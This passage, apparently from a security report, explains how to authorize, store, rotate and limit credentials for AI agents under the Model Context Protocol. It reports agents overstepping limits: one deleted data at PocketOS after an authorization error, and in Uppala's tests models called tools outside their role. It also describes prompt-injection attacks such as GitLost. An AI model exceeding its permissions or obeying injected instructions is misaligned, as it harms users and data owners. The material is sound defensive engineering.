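A thief might also intercept the code on its way back to the client. The client therefore creates a secret before it opens the browser, and sends the authorization server a value derived from that secret. It reveals the secret itself only when it redeems the code, so a thief who has only the code cannot redeem it. This technique is called PKCE, and the client must refuse to continue if the authorization server does not advertise support for it.

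The July revision also removed sessions from the Model Context Protocol. A server that needs to remember unfinished work, such as a refund Dana has started but not confirmed, now gives the model a reference to that work, called a handle. The model passes the handle back as an ordinary argument. Handles can leak or be guessed, so the protocol forbids servers from accepting them as proof of identity. The billing server should store Dana's draft refund under the user ID from her verified token and reject the handle if it arrives with another user's token.

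### Authorization is still optional

None of these steps protects a server that does not require a token. Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorization optional in its June 2025 revision, and it is still optional in the current one. A weather server may not need authorization, but one that issues refunds does, and the company has to require it itself.

Many operators have not decided whose authority a call carries. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, who found that more than 40% exposed tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

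Frequent changes to the rules may be part of the reason. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July revision as the protocol's fifth.

| Revision | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules yet |
| March 2025 | First rules, based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Separated the tool server's role from the authorization server's and required the `resource` parameter |
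| November 2025 | Recommended public metadata documents for client registration |
| July 2026 | Required clients to check any issuer identifier they receive, tied client credentials to one issuer and deprecated dynamic registration |

A company that connects to other people's clients should find out which revision they follow, since an older client may skip the issuer check.

### Audience checks and the ban on forwarding tokens

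The client uses the `resource` parameter to identify the server where it intends to use the token, and an authorization server that supports the parameter records that server as the token's audience. Suppose the company's authorization server also issues tokens for a calendar server that a contractor runs. Dana's client has to send the calendar server a token with every request. If the billing server accepted any token from the company's authorization server, the contractor could copy Dana's calendar token and try to issue refunds with it. The billing server prevents this by checking that it is the token's intended audience. This check does not help if someone steals the billing token itself, which is one reason to keep token lifetimes short.

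The client must send the parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it, so a correct request does not guarantee a correctly bound token. The company can test this by presenting the calendar token to the billing server, which should respond with status 401.

Forwarding a token undermines the same protection. For Dana's token to work at both the billing server and the payment processor, at least one of them would have to accept a token issued for the other. An attacker who broke into one service could then collect tokens that worked at the other. Model Context Protocol adds that if a tool server forwards tokens without checking them, a thief can extract data by sending a stolen token through it. The tool server may also be unable to tell its clients apart, because it may not be able to read a token that another service's authorization server issued.

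Even a tool server that only relays calls and has no controls to bypass benefits from having its own tokens from the start. Developers often add limits to a relay later, which is easier if it already has its own tokens. If the downstream service cannot issue the billing server a token, the billing server can fall back on a service account.

### Tool servers that use another service's login

Some tool servers act as proxies for a service that another company runs, such as a mail provider, and send users to that service's login page. The tool server identifies itself to the mail provider with one fixed client ID for all the clients that connect through it. In some configurations, this creates the flaw that MCP's documents call the confused deputy problem.

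Model Context Protocol describes an attack on a tool server that uses the same client ID at a mail provider for all of its clients. Dana approves the tool server at the mail provider, which leaves a cookie in Dana's browser to remember the approval. An attacker later registers a new client with the tool server and persuades Dana to click a link. Because the cookie is present and the client ID is the same, the mail provider skips its consent screen. The tool server then sends the resulting code to the attacker's client, which can now access Dana's mail even though Dana never approved that client.

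The tool server can prevent this by obtaining the user's consent for each client separately, before it sends the user to the mail provider. It must record which clients each user has approved. Its consent page must name the client, list the permissions the client wants at the mail provider and show the address that will receive the result. The tool server must also reject any return address that does not exactly match the one the client registered.

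During a login, the tool server sets a cookie that lets it recognise the user's browser when the mail provider sends it back. If the server sets that cookie before the user has approved the client, an attacker can skip the consent page.

### A token that names the user and the agent

The usual way to produce a delegated token is token exchange, an OAuth extension in which a program trades one token for another. In the billing example, the client sends the company's authorization server two tokens. The `subject_token` represents Dana, on whose behalf the client is asking, and the `actor_token` represents the assistant, which will do the work. If policy allows the combination, the authorization server returns a new token with claims like these, where short names replace the web addresses that a real token would normally contain:

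```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "billing-server",
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "scope": "invoices:read refunds:write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-assistant"
  }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the company's authorization server, the subject (`sub`) is Dana, and the audience (`aud`) is the billing server. The token expires at the time in `exp`, given in seconds since the start of 1970. The `act` claim identifies the assistant as the actor, the party using Dana's authority. Because the token identifies both Dana and the assistant, the billing server can let Dana refund $100 through the ordinary billing screen but only $50 through the assistant.

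The authorization server needs some basis for deciding that the assistant may act for Dana. Jones and colleagues define one option, a `may_act` claim in Dana's original token that names a party eligible to act for her. If the client sends only Dana's token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if the client also sends a token for the assistant, the authorization server decides whether to name the assistant in the token it issues. MCP does not require tokens to name the agent either, so a company that wants both names in its logs should inspect the tokens it issues.

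When a token is exchanged again, the service that receives the new token can't use the agent's identity to decide access. Suppose the billing server trades the token above for one that the company's billing database accepts. The new token still has Dana as its subject, but the billing server is now the current actor, and the assistant appears in a second `act` claim nested inside the first. Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The database can therefore log that the assistant was involved, but a rule such as "no agent may delete an account" must be enforced earlier, either by the billing server or by the authorization server when it issues the new token.

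Developers of OAuth are still working out how to represent and validate delegation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) observes that existing specifications provide the `act` claim but no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token. It proposes one with separate fields for the registered client, the person who authorized the work and the actor. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that token exchange has no common rules for validating a chain of actors over several exchanges, and proposes six profiles that would supply them. Both are drafts, so for now two vendors may record the same delegation differently.

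### An administrator's policy in place of each user's consent

In the standard MCP flow, each of the company's 200 support employees has to separately approve the billing server and every other tool server they use. Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional MCP extension, replaces these approvals with a policy that an administrator sets at the company's identity provider, the service that handles employees' sign-in. Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* on June 18 that the extension was stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic added it to Claude, and several tool server operators, including Atlassian and Figma, adopted it.

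The flow relies on a signed statement called an identity assertion authorization grant. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how it would work for Dana:

1. Dana signs in to the client through the company's identity provider, which gives the client a token that proves Dana's identity.
2. The client asks the identity provider to exchange this token for an assertion addressed to the billing server's authorization server.
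3. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy, for example whether Dana belongs to the support group. If the policy does not allow the connection, the client gets no assertion.
4. The client presents the assertion to the billing server's authorization server, which validates it and issues an access token.

Dana sees a login page but no consent screen for the billing server. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) still allows the billing server's authorization server to grant fewer scopes than the assertion lists, or to refuse altogether.

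The extension is stable, but the assertion it depends on is not yet a finished standard. The May 2026 draft by Parecki and colleagues had an expiry date of November 22. It requires the assertion to identify the user and the client, but it makes the `act` claim optional and leaves the handling of an `actor_token` to future extensions. Parecki and colleagues warn that those extensions need to consider that a client might combine a real user's token with an unrelated actor's and so overstate what that actor may do. They also caution that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. If the company runs three agents inside one client, tokens from this flow may not show which agent issued a refund.

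Clients should declare support in their `initialize` request, according to the extension's guide, but the July revision of MCP abolished that request. Under that revision, clients declare what they support in the metadata of each request.

### What central control gains and loses

Companies have a strong case for central control. When employees approve connections one by one, nobody has a complete list. Okta, which leads the protocol behind the extension, also objects that administrators cannot see the consent screens and that the resulting access becomes a standing privilege. Employees can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Under enterprise-managed authorization, employees do not choose an account, and administrators can see in one console who can reach what.

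Central control also makes it easier to withdraw access when someone leaves. Model Context Protocol describes this revocation as immediate across all clients, but the only certain immediate effect is that no new tokens are issued. In an example from the draft by Parecki and colleagues, the assertion lasts five minutes but the access token obtained with it lasts 24 hours. Unless the billing server's authorization server is notified that Dana has left, such a token could keep working until the next day.

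The company loses a sign that the user wanted the connection. Under the standard flow, a record that Dana approved the billing server shows at least that Dana had some use for it. Under the extension, every server that an administrator has enabled for Dana's group connects when Dana first logs in. If the policy covers the whole support department, 200 assistants can issue refunds from the first morning, including the assistants of employees who only look up invoices. An agent may use a connection that its user doesn't need and would mostly ignore.

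Removing the consent screens loses only weak evidence. Dana consented to the connection, possibly weeks earlier, and not to any particular refund. People who see many consent screens also tend to stop reading them. An injected refund would pass with or without the screens. But the screens did limit how many connections existed, so an administrator who removes them should limit connections another way.

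For the billing assistant, central control is probably the better choice, with two adjustments. The administrator can enable refunds only for the employees who issue them. The client can also leave the billing connection off until an employee switches it on, which restores some evidence of the employee's intent without requiring another login.

For consumer applications, however, MCP's guide calls consent by each user "ideal" because it lets people control what reaches their data, and there is usually no employer to set a policy for them. Parecki and colleagues also advise against using the assertion for public clients, which cannot securely store a secret of their own, and recommend the ordinary flow with a consent screen instead.

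### Whether the standards combine

A company could use MCP's flow to obtain tokens, token exchange to name the agent, and other standards to tie each token to one machine. *Delegation Without Trust*, dated August 31, 2026, examines whether such standards together provide adequate control when one agent delegates work to another. Both of its authors work at VotalAI, which sells a product for governing agents.

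Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker fully controls everything the model writes. To pass their test, a system must still keep the agent within the authority someone gave it, prevent anyone from using the agent's credentials on another machine, and log who delegated what. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task does not need, and a compromised sub-agent (an agent that another agent has given part of a task). From these they derive eight requirements, including that authority can only narrow each time an agent delegates and that the model never makes the access decision.

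They first built a runtime that followed what they regard as common practice. The runtime gave the main agent one broad token, passed that token unchanged to sub-agents, and let the model decide which actions to take. All four attacks succeeded, which is unsurprising because nothing outside the model checked its actions.

They then assessed MCP and three popular frameworks for building agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's July 2026 specification. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default, though none claims to be an authorization system. MCP did better, mainly because its tokens are short-lived and work at only one server, but it has no mechanism for narrowing authority at each delegation.

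Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine standards and token formats, including MCP's authorization rules, against the same eight requirements. They conclude that no single one meets all eight, but their table shows that even all nine together fully meet only six, because none fully provides revocation or a complete audit log. The ratings are their own reading of the specifications and are not entirely consistent. For revocation and rotation, MCP gets partial credit in the comparison of frameworks and none in the comparison of standards. For audit, it gets none in the comparison of frameworks and partial credit in the comparison of standards.

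To show that the pieces can work together, they wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues the tokens and checks every tool call. Each time an agent delegates a task, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only that task and works only for the agent that receives it. If the billing assistant asked a sub-agent to draft an email about invoice 2041, the sub-agent's token would let it read that invoice but not issue a refund.

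| Test | Result with the broker |
|---|---|
| The four threats | Blocked all four |
| Eleven attacks on the broker's own design | Blocked all eleven |
| 200,000 random or altered tokens | Accepted none |
| Actions open to a compromised sub-agent, out of 8,100 | 1.5 on average over 2,000 simulated cases (8,100 with a shared token) |
| Time for each decision | About 2.6 microseconds |

The speed is useful evidence that these checks need not slow an agent down, since a model takes far longer to write a call. The rejection of random tokens is less informative, because any sound signature scheme would reject them. So is the average of 1.5 actions, which reflects how small the simulated tasks were. The paper acknowledges that the size of the reduction depends on this. The more general result is that the number of actions a sub-agent could take matched the size of its task, however many tools the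 system had.

An attacker who could pass as the legitimate agent's machine was still able to use a stolen token, so the design depends on how well the company verifies its machines. The broker was not tested with a live model or connected to any of the frameworks, and its code has not been released.

The broker also does not show whether the standards themselves work together, because its tokens and machine identities imitate existing standards and a single program issues and checks all of them. Dana's refund involves an identity provider, an authorization server and a payment processor, possibly from three vendors, and each would have to interpret the delegation the same way. Dantuluri and Sundi note that no standard yet specifies a token that is narrowed, short-lived and tied to one agent at each step.

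Their result for the confused deputy covers only part of the threat, which they define as an agent that is authorized to do something its user did not intend. The broker can refuse only calls that fall outside the token's limits, so an injected refund within those limits would still go through.

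## Storing, delivering and rotating credentials

Some program has to store the token that names both Dana and the assistant, and the billing server's own keys must be stored too. Anyone who copies the payment processor's key can issue refunds, bypassing the assistant, the billing server and Dana's $100 limit.

### Where credentials sit

A local tool server often gets its key from a configuration file on the user's machine, which lists the servers the client should start and the values to pass to each. Developers commit these files to version control with the keys still in them. Setup guides encourage developers to store keys this way. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, guides for popular MCP servers show the API key on the command line or in the JSON configuration file, and examples for PostgreSQL include the whole connection string, including the password. Trend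 Micro, in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, examined the code of 19,402 MCP servers and found that 48% recommended a `.env` file, a text file of environment variables. It considers neither the configuration file nor the `.env` file secure, since both gather several secrets in one place.

A key in an environment variable need not come from a file, but programs that the server starts usually inherit the variable, and an agent that can run shell commands in the same environment can print it. The server must also hold the key in memory while using it, so disk encryption does not protect the key from someone who controls the running process.

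The worst place for a key is the model's context. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026), when a user pastes a key into a chat, copies can end up in the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, all of which developers built to retain text. Nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy, so the only safe response is to replace the key.

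Few MCP servers yet use the token flows that MCP's authorization rules describe. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers that found 88% needed credentials. About 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth.

### Leaked secrets on public GitHub

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans new commits on public GitHub. Its detectors recognise the formats of known providers' keys and use machine learning to classify passwords and other secrets with no fixed format. For some types of credential, it then checks with the provider's service whether the credential works.

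In 2025 this method found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when GitGuardian tested them. Some of the other 91% may also have worked, because many kinds of secret can't be tested automatically. The count also excludes private code, where developers are less careful. Of the internal repositories that GitGuardian monitored, 32.2% held at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

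In January 2026, GitGuardian also retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. These secrets come from all kinds of software (MCP did not exist in 2022), and GitGuardian estimates that about a tenth of valid secrets can do little harm. But by its figures, owners had replaced 23% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2025 and only 36% of those from 2022, so a leaked secret that still works after a year will probably keep working for several more.

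Owners leave credentials in place mostly because they fear an outage. A credential that started in one file may also be in a build system, a container image and a contractor's notes, and replacing it breaks anything that still relies on a copy the owner forgot. GitGuardian analyzed data from 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious program that harvested secrets from developers' machines, and found each live secret in about eight places on the same machine.

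### Moving secrets to a vault

A vault releases a secret only to programs it has authenticated, and it can log each release. If the billing server fetches the processor's key from a vault and holds it only in memory, there is no key file to commit by accident, and the company can change the key in one place.

The billing server still has to prove its identity to the vault. If it uses a password stored in a configuration file, the company gains very little from using the vault. It is better for the platform that runs the server to issue a short-lived signed statement of the server's identity. GitGuardian recommends SPIFFE, an open standard for such statements.

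Who may read from the vault matters just as much, because an agent that can fetch the key itself will bring it into the model's context. GitGuardian advises that clients should own the secrets and supply them to tool servers on request. This is reasonable for a local server that uses the user's own key, but for the billing server it would put the processor's key on 200 clients, each connected to a model.

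Vaults also concentrate risk. GitGuardian's researchers found that a flaw in Smithery, a popular registry and host for MCP servers, exposed an overprivileged token. An attacker could have used that one token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and access the keys of thousands of customers. A company that keeps all its credentials in one store should protect that store with its strictest controls.

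### Adding the credential outside the model's reach

A broker is a program that holds a credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. The agent sends a request with no credential, or with a placeholder. The broker checks that it has a credential for the destination, writes the real credential into the request, forwards it and returns the response. In Docker's version, the agent's sandbox contains only a dummy value such as `proxy-managed`, and the real credential stays on the host machine. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes "zero-secret agents", whose model credentials and GitHub token are kept in separate containers from the agent.

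*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports on a healthcare deployment where an audit had found keys in shell start-up files, configuration files that any user could read, and `.env` files. The remedy was a second container beside each agent. This container holds all the keys and limits the rate, size and destinations of requests. An intruder who takes over the agent can still send requests through the container but cannot steal the keys.

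Anthropic keeps OAuth tokens for MCP servers in a vault outside the environment where Claude runs code, and a proxy makes the calls. Anthropic says it did not rely on narrow scopes alone because choosing a narrow scope means guessing what the model cannot do with a limited token, and that guess becomes less reliable as models improve.

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested the broker in Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, from the outside. They ran code in the product's sandbox and found no credentials in environment variables, in the files where they are usually stored or in the headers of outgoing requests. A call to GitHub still succeeded, which showed that the broker was adding the credential. Three services that echo back whatever they receive got no credential, and a call to an unrelated service failed because it had none. All 16 security checks passed.

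A second connection, to an economic data service, failed because the broker put the key in a header, while the service expected it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but a developer in a hurry might well respond by pasting the key into the code. Kenney and colleagues also ran only sixteen checks and did not test redirects, which might carry a credential to another server.

The billing server is already a broker for the payment processor's key. A company gains most from adding a broker on machines where the agent can run code or where local servers start with keys in their environment. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker for such machines that gives the agent a narrowly defined action instead of general access to a service.

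### Issuing credentials for one task

A vault can also create credentials instead of storing them. When the assistant begins work on invoice 2041, the vault could create a temporary account on the billing database and delete it fifteen minutes later. A thief who finds the password in a log the next day cannot use it, and the database's records show which task used which account.

In Ganesan's design, an agent running in the cloud gets a new key for each task. If work moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets its own key with the same or narrower limits, and the laptop's key stays on the laptop. This avoids copying one secret to eight places.

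The vault can create credentials only if the downstream service supports it. Many databases let an administrator create accounts programmatically, but a payment processor may offer the company only one long-lived key. The vault also needs standing permission to create accounts, which makes its own credential more valuable than any it issues.

### Binding a token to its holder

Per-task tokens are usually still bearer tokens, so a thief can use them until they expire. A holder-bound token works only together with a private key. The OAuth extension DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession) does this as follows:

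1. The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it asks for an access token, it signs a short statement with the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token.
3. With each call, the client signs a new statement that contains the HTTP method, the server's address, the time and a unique number.
4. The billing server checks the signature against the fingerprint and refuses statements that are old or that it has seen before.

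A thief who finds the token in a log cannot sign the statement. But the statement does not cover the body of the request, so it doesn't show which tool the caller meant to call. MCP clients send every tool call by the same method to the same address, so a statement signed for `read_invoice` would work equally well for `issue_refund`.

Mutual TLS achieves a similar result at the connection level. The client presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the token contains the certificate's fingerprint. The client doesn't have to sign a statement for each call, but the company has to issue certificates to all its clients, and a gateway that ends the encrypted connection must pass the certificate's details to the server behind it.

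Either method fails if the private key is stored in the same folder as the token. Ganesan therefore proposes keeping the key in secure hardware, such as a laptop's security chip, which signs on request but never releases the key. Malicious software could still ask the chip to sign, so a separate program would refuse requests from any process it had not started. Ganesan concedes that some operating systems cannot reliably tell whether the program started a given process. The design has not been implemented.

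Ganesan uses five real incidents to show what binding a token to one machine can and can't prevent. The Shai-Hulud worm stole publishing tokens that worked from any machine. Bound tokens would have been useless on any other machine. In another incident, a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. Binding wouldn't have stopped this, because the agent used its own token on its own machine and every proof of possession would have been valid.

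### Delegating one operation instead of the secret

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which ties the use of a secret to one exact operation. The protocol adds a custodian, a broker that stores the secret encrypted and cannot decrypt it without a person's passkey (a sign-in key stored on a phone, computer or security key).

Suppose the assistant proposes a $40 refund on invoice 2041. The custodian sends the proposal to Dana's phone with a random value that works once. The phone displays the operation, and if Dana approves, the passkey signs

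β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)),

where o is the exact description of the operation, r is the random value, H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The label only prevents the signature from serving some other purpose. In the same step the passkey produces the key that unlocks the stored secret. The custodian recomputes β from the operation it received, checks the signature, unlocks the secret, makes the call and returns only the result. If anyone had changed $40 to $400 on the way, β would differ and the custodian would refuse.

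Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that SUDP has six. The seventh, secrecy against an attacker who can read the custodian's memory while it works, requires special hardware. The proofs also assume that the phone displays the operation faithfully and that the operation's description leaves out nothing that matters.

In their benchmark of computing time, a direct call with a bearer token averaged 0.45 milliseconds over 100 runs on one machine, and a call through SUDP averaged 1.21 milliseconds. Software stood in for the passkey, and the figures exclude the seconds a person spends reading and approving. That time is the main burden, and Yu and colleagues list it as an open question. The benchmark therefore shows that the cryptography adds little computing time, but not whether support employees could work this way all day.

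SUDP also allows standing grants, which let an agent repeat a type of operation until an expiry date without a new approval. The user gets fewer approval requests, but the custodian has to keep the unlocking key available, and a call caused by prompt injection will succeed if the grant covers it. Single approvals provide evidence from outside the model that a person approved a specific operation, such as a refund. A token doesn't provide that evidence, though a person can still approve a bad refund.

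### The arithmetic of rotation

Suppose that a company rotates a secret once every period T. If a thief copies it at a random moment t within that period, it stays usable for T − t, and the average over all moments is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) dt = T/2.

| Rotation period | Average time a stolen secret works | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
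| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |

A stolen secret stays usable for longer on average when credentials are rotated at irregular intervals than at regular intervals of the same average length. If a team means to rotate every 90 days but alternates between 30 and 150, a theft at a random time is more likely to fall in a long interval. The stolen secret then works for an average of (30² + 150²) / (2 × 180) = 65 days instead of 45.

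The formula assumes that the old secret stops working at the moment of rotation and that the thief cannot steal the next one. Malicious software still on the machine can read the new file. An access token that expires after an hour also gives little protection if the thief takes the refresh token too, a longer-lived credential that a client uses to get new access tokens. In May 2026 the NSA noted that MCP's core specification does not require expiry or rotation, so a company should check the lifetimes its own authorization server sets.

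### What rotation and hiding cannot do

Rotation limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. It does little to stop a legitimate holder from misusing a valid one, because misuse takes only seconds, as the deletion at PocketOS did. Shortening the billing token's life from an hour to five minutes would not stop a refund triggered by an injected instruction.

Hiding a credential from the agent has the same limit, because the agent can still use it through the tool. In March 2026, GitHub published its account of running agents without secrets in GitHub Agentic Workflows. On July 6, the security company Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack on that product. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* recounts that a public issue could steer a workflow into reading private repositories and posting a public comment. The attacker didn't need a token, only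 a workflow that had broad read access and could write somewhere public.

Kenney and colleagues reach a similar view of their own employer's product. They score risks out of 25, with 25 the most serious. By their estimate, a vault with a broker reduces the risk of a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but reduces the risk from a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are the vendor's own judgement, though a vendor has little reason to understate its product's benefits.

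### Servers that read a secret once

Many tool servers read their credentials only at startup. After a rotation, such a server keeps sending the old key and gets errors until someone restarts it. The same happens to clients. When users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, kept getting authorization errors, a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Stream error* suggested that the editor extension might be holding an old token in memory. The reply advised signing out and quitting the editor completely.

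When an agent encounters an error of this kind, the consequences can go beyond interrupted work, as they did after the credential mismatch at PocketOS. An agent that receives an authorization error should stop and report it.

The usual remedy is to keep the old key valid alongside the new one until every server has restarted. This overlap also lengthens the time a stolen key stays valid. If keys rotate every T days and overlap for d days, that time averages T/2 + d days, or 52 days with 90-day rotation and a week's overlap. A server that fetches its key from the vault again whenever a call fails needs a much shorter overlap. A broker also helps, because only the broker then needs the new key.

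### Parallel agents and single-use refresh tokens

Many authorization servers rotate refresh tokens on every use. The client presents its refresh token and receives a new access token and a new refresh token, and the old refresh token stops working. If the old token appears again, the server treats this as a sign that two parties hold it and that one may have stolen it. The server cannot distinguish a thief from the legitimate client, so it may cancel every token issued from that login.

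Parallel agents can set off this alarm by themselves. Suppose Dana has the assistant open in two windows that share one login:

1. Both windows hold refresh token R0, and the access token expires.
2. The first window presents R0 and receives R1.
3. The second window, which still has R0 in memory, presents it a moment later.
4. The authorization server detects reuse and cancels R1 as well.
5. Both windows ask Dana to sign in again.

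WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026) warns that simultaneous refreshes can disconnect a user entirely. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* tells operators of automated Codex jobs to keep one credential file for each machine or each sequence of jobs, and never to share it between jobs that run at once. It lists reasons a refresh may stop working, including that another machine or job rotated the token first. Restoring an old copy of the file causes the same failure.

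For most automation, OpenAI recommends an API key instead. This removes the conflict but brings back the kind of long-lived secret that rotation was meant to replace.

The cause is less clear in *OAuth MCPs still require daily re-auth on 3.3.30*, a May 2026 report from a user of the coding tool Cursor. With about four windows open, at least one MCP server required a new login within a day. The user blamed the windows' separate token stores and also suspected that Cursor was not using its refresh tokens properly. *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server*, a change to Codex's code, deals with a rarer case in which two copies of Codex hold the same tokens in memory and the user signs in to a different account. The busy copy then refreshes its token but does not save the new one, because the token file now belongs to the other account, and the idle copy is left with the old token.

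Some services let clients reuse a refresh token for a short time. A developer's post on Shopify's forum, *Is the 1-hour refresh-token retry window a stable contract*, describes a one-hour window in which a repeated refresh gets the same response. Under strict rotation, the developer points out, a retry would cancel the shop's active token, and the app would stop working until the merchant opened it again.

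In a 2020 exchange among developers of OAuth, which Sascha quotes in *Implementation questions around refresh token rotation*, Aaron Parecki objected that attacks inside a grace period would be hard to detect, and David Waite said the period also hides the conflict itself. Neil added in the same source that many attackers can read the client's storage repeatedly, so rotation catches only some of them anyway.

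Another option, suggested in the message Neil was answering, is not to rotate refresh tokens for clients that authenticate with a private key or mutual TLS. A stolen refresh token is useless without the client's key, so the server has less need for rotation's theft detection, which honest clients also trigger. This suits a company that runs its own client on a server, but it is harder to arrange for programs on employees' laptops, each with its own storage.

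Where rotation stays in use, the company should make sure only one program refreshes each login. Dana's two windows could request access tokens from a single background process, which alone would hold the refresh token. If several processes must share the store, WorkOS recommends a conditional write instead of the usual lock. A conditional write succeeds only if no other process has changed the stored token first. Separate logins for each window would also work, but Dana would have to sign in more often, and there would be more tokens to cancel when Dana leaves.

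## Limiting permissions to what the work needs

Storing a credential safely and rotating it often does not change what it allows, so the company also has to apply least privilege. This principle is harder to apply to agents than to people because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, agents are valuable for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools and credentials at the start.

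### From tasks to permissions

The procedure starts with a list of tasks. For each one, the company records which tools and data it takes. Suppose that the 200 support employees make about 10,000 requests a month:

| Task | Requests a month | Tools | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a bill | 7,000 | `search_customer`, `read_invoice` | One customer's invoices |
| Send a copy of an invoice | 2,000 | The same two and `send_email` | The same, and the customer's address |
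| Refund a wrong charge | 1,000, from 60 employees | The first two and `issue_refund` | The charges on one invoice |
| Close an account | 6 | `search_customer`, `delete_account` | One customer's record |

Logs help fill in such a table, but they record what the agent did, which may be more than the task required. A company that copies its permissions from the logs can make that excess permanent. Someone who knows the work should go through each task and decide which calls it needs.

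The company can then cut permissions at five levels.

| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The server's own downstream credentials | A database account that can change or delete any record, and a processor account that can refund up to $5,000 | A database account that can read customers and invoices and add refund records, and a separate processor account for the assistant's refunds, capped at $50 each |
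| Tools the agent can see | All five, for all 200 employees | Three for everyone, `issue_refund` for the 60 who use it, `delete_account` for nobody |
| Scopes on the token | Every scope the server lists | `invoices:read` at first, others when a task needs them |
| Permitted arguments | Any amount and any email address | At most $50 a refund and $150 per employee per day, and email only to the customer's address on file |
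| Combinations of tools | Any tools, for any mix of customers | One customer per conversation |

The levels can't replace one another, because a scope can't express an amount of money and a limit on amounts doesn't restrict a tool that deletes accounts. Surapani and colleagues would also limit the data that a tool returns. `read_invoice` doesn't need to return a full card number, and omitting it prevents the model from leaking it.

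### The server's own credentials

The downstream credential limits what a tool server can do. If the billing server's account has no permission to delete, the database will refuse a deletion even if a bug in the server lets it through. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends limiting privilege at each identity layer so that one bad call does limited damage.

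A task may have no single smallest permission, because two or more choices are each sufficient and each allows something the others do not. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the operations each permission allows. This problem occurred in about 30% of the tasks Xu built from the table for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, files and directories, and in 3.2% of those built from Google's finer-grained permissions. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these are not rates for the tasks that agents are given in practice.

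In one of the Google examples, a program needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The `bigquery` permission allows 286 operations across 10 services, and by Xu's count 144 of them change something. The alternative, `cloud-platform.read-only`, allows 565 operations across 27 services, of which Xu counts 61 as changes. Which permission is safer depends on what the agent can do. Wide read access is probably worse for an agent that reads text from strangers and can send email, because it increases what can leak. If the agent has no way to send data out, the ability to make changes is the bigger concern.

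A vendor's risk rating may not show which of the permissions that are enough for a task grants the least. Microsoft gives its highest risk level, 4, to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which programs request operations) and to another that reaches 11, although either is enough to list and create a certain kind of grant. Xu asked six models to pick the permission that granted the least from lists that also included needlessly large ones. The models avoided the needlessly large ones in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% they picked a permission when another was at least as small on all four of Xu's measures (operations, changes, services reached and administrative functions) and smaller on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which for the billing server would be the engineer who sets up its accounts.

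### The tools an agent can see

Developers often try to restrict an agent with its system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested this with 200 tasks, each designed to draw a model towards a tool outside its role. In one task, an analytics agent receives a message from someone who claims to be the chief financial officer and wants an urgent $5,000 refund. Each task gave the model between 71 and 182 tools, some from its own area and some from a forbidden one. Uppala compared three conditions: no guidance, a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, and a proxy that removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it.

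| Model | Forbidden calls, no guidance | Limits in the prompt | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

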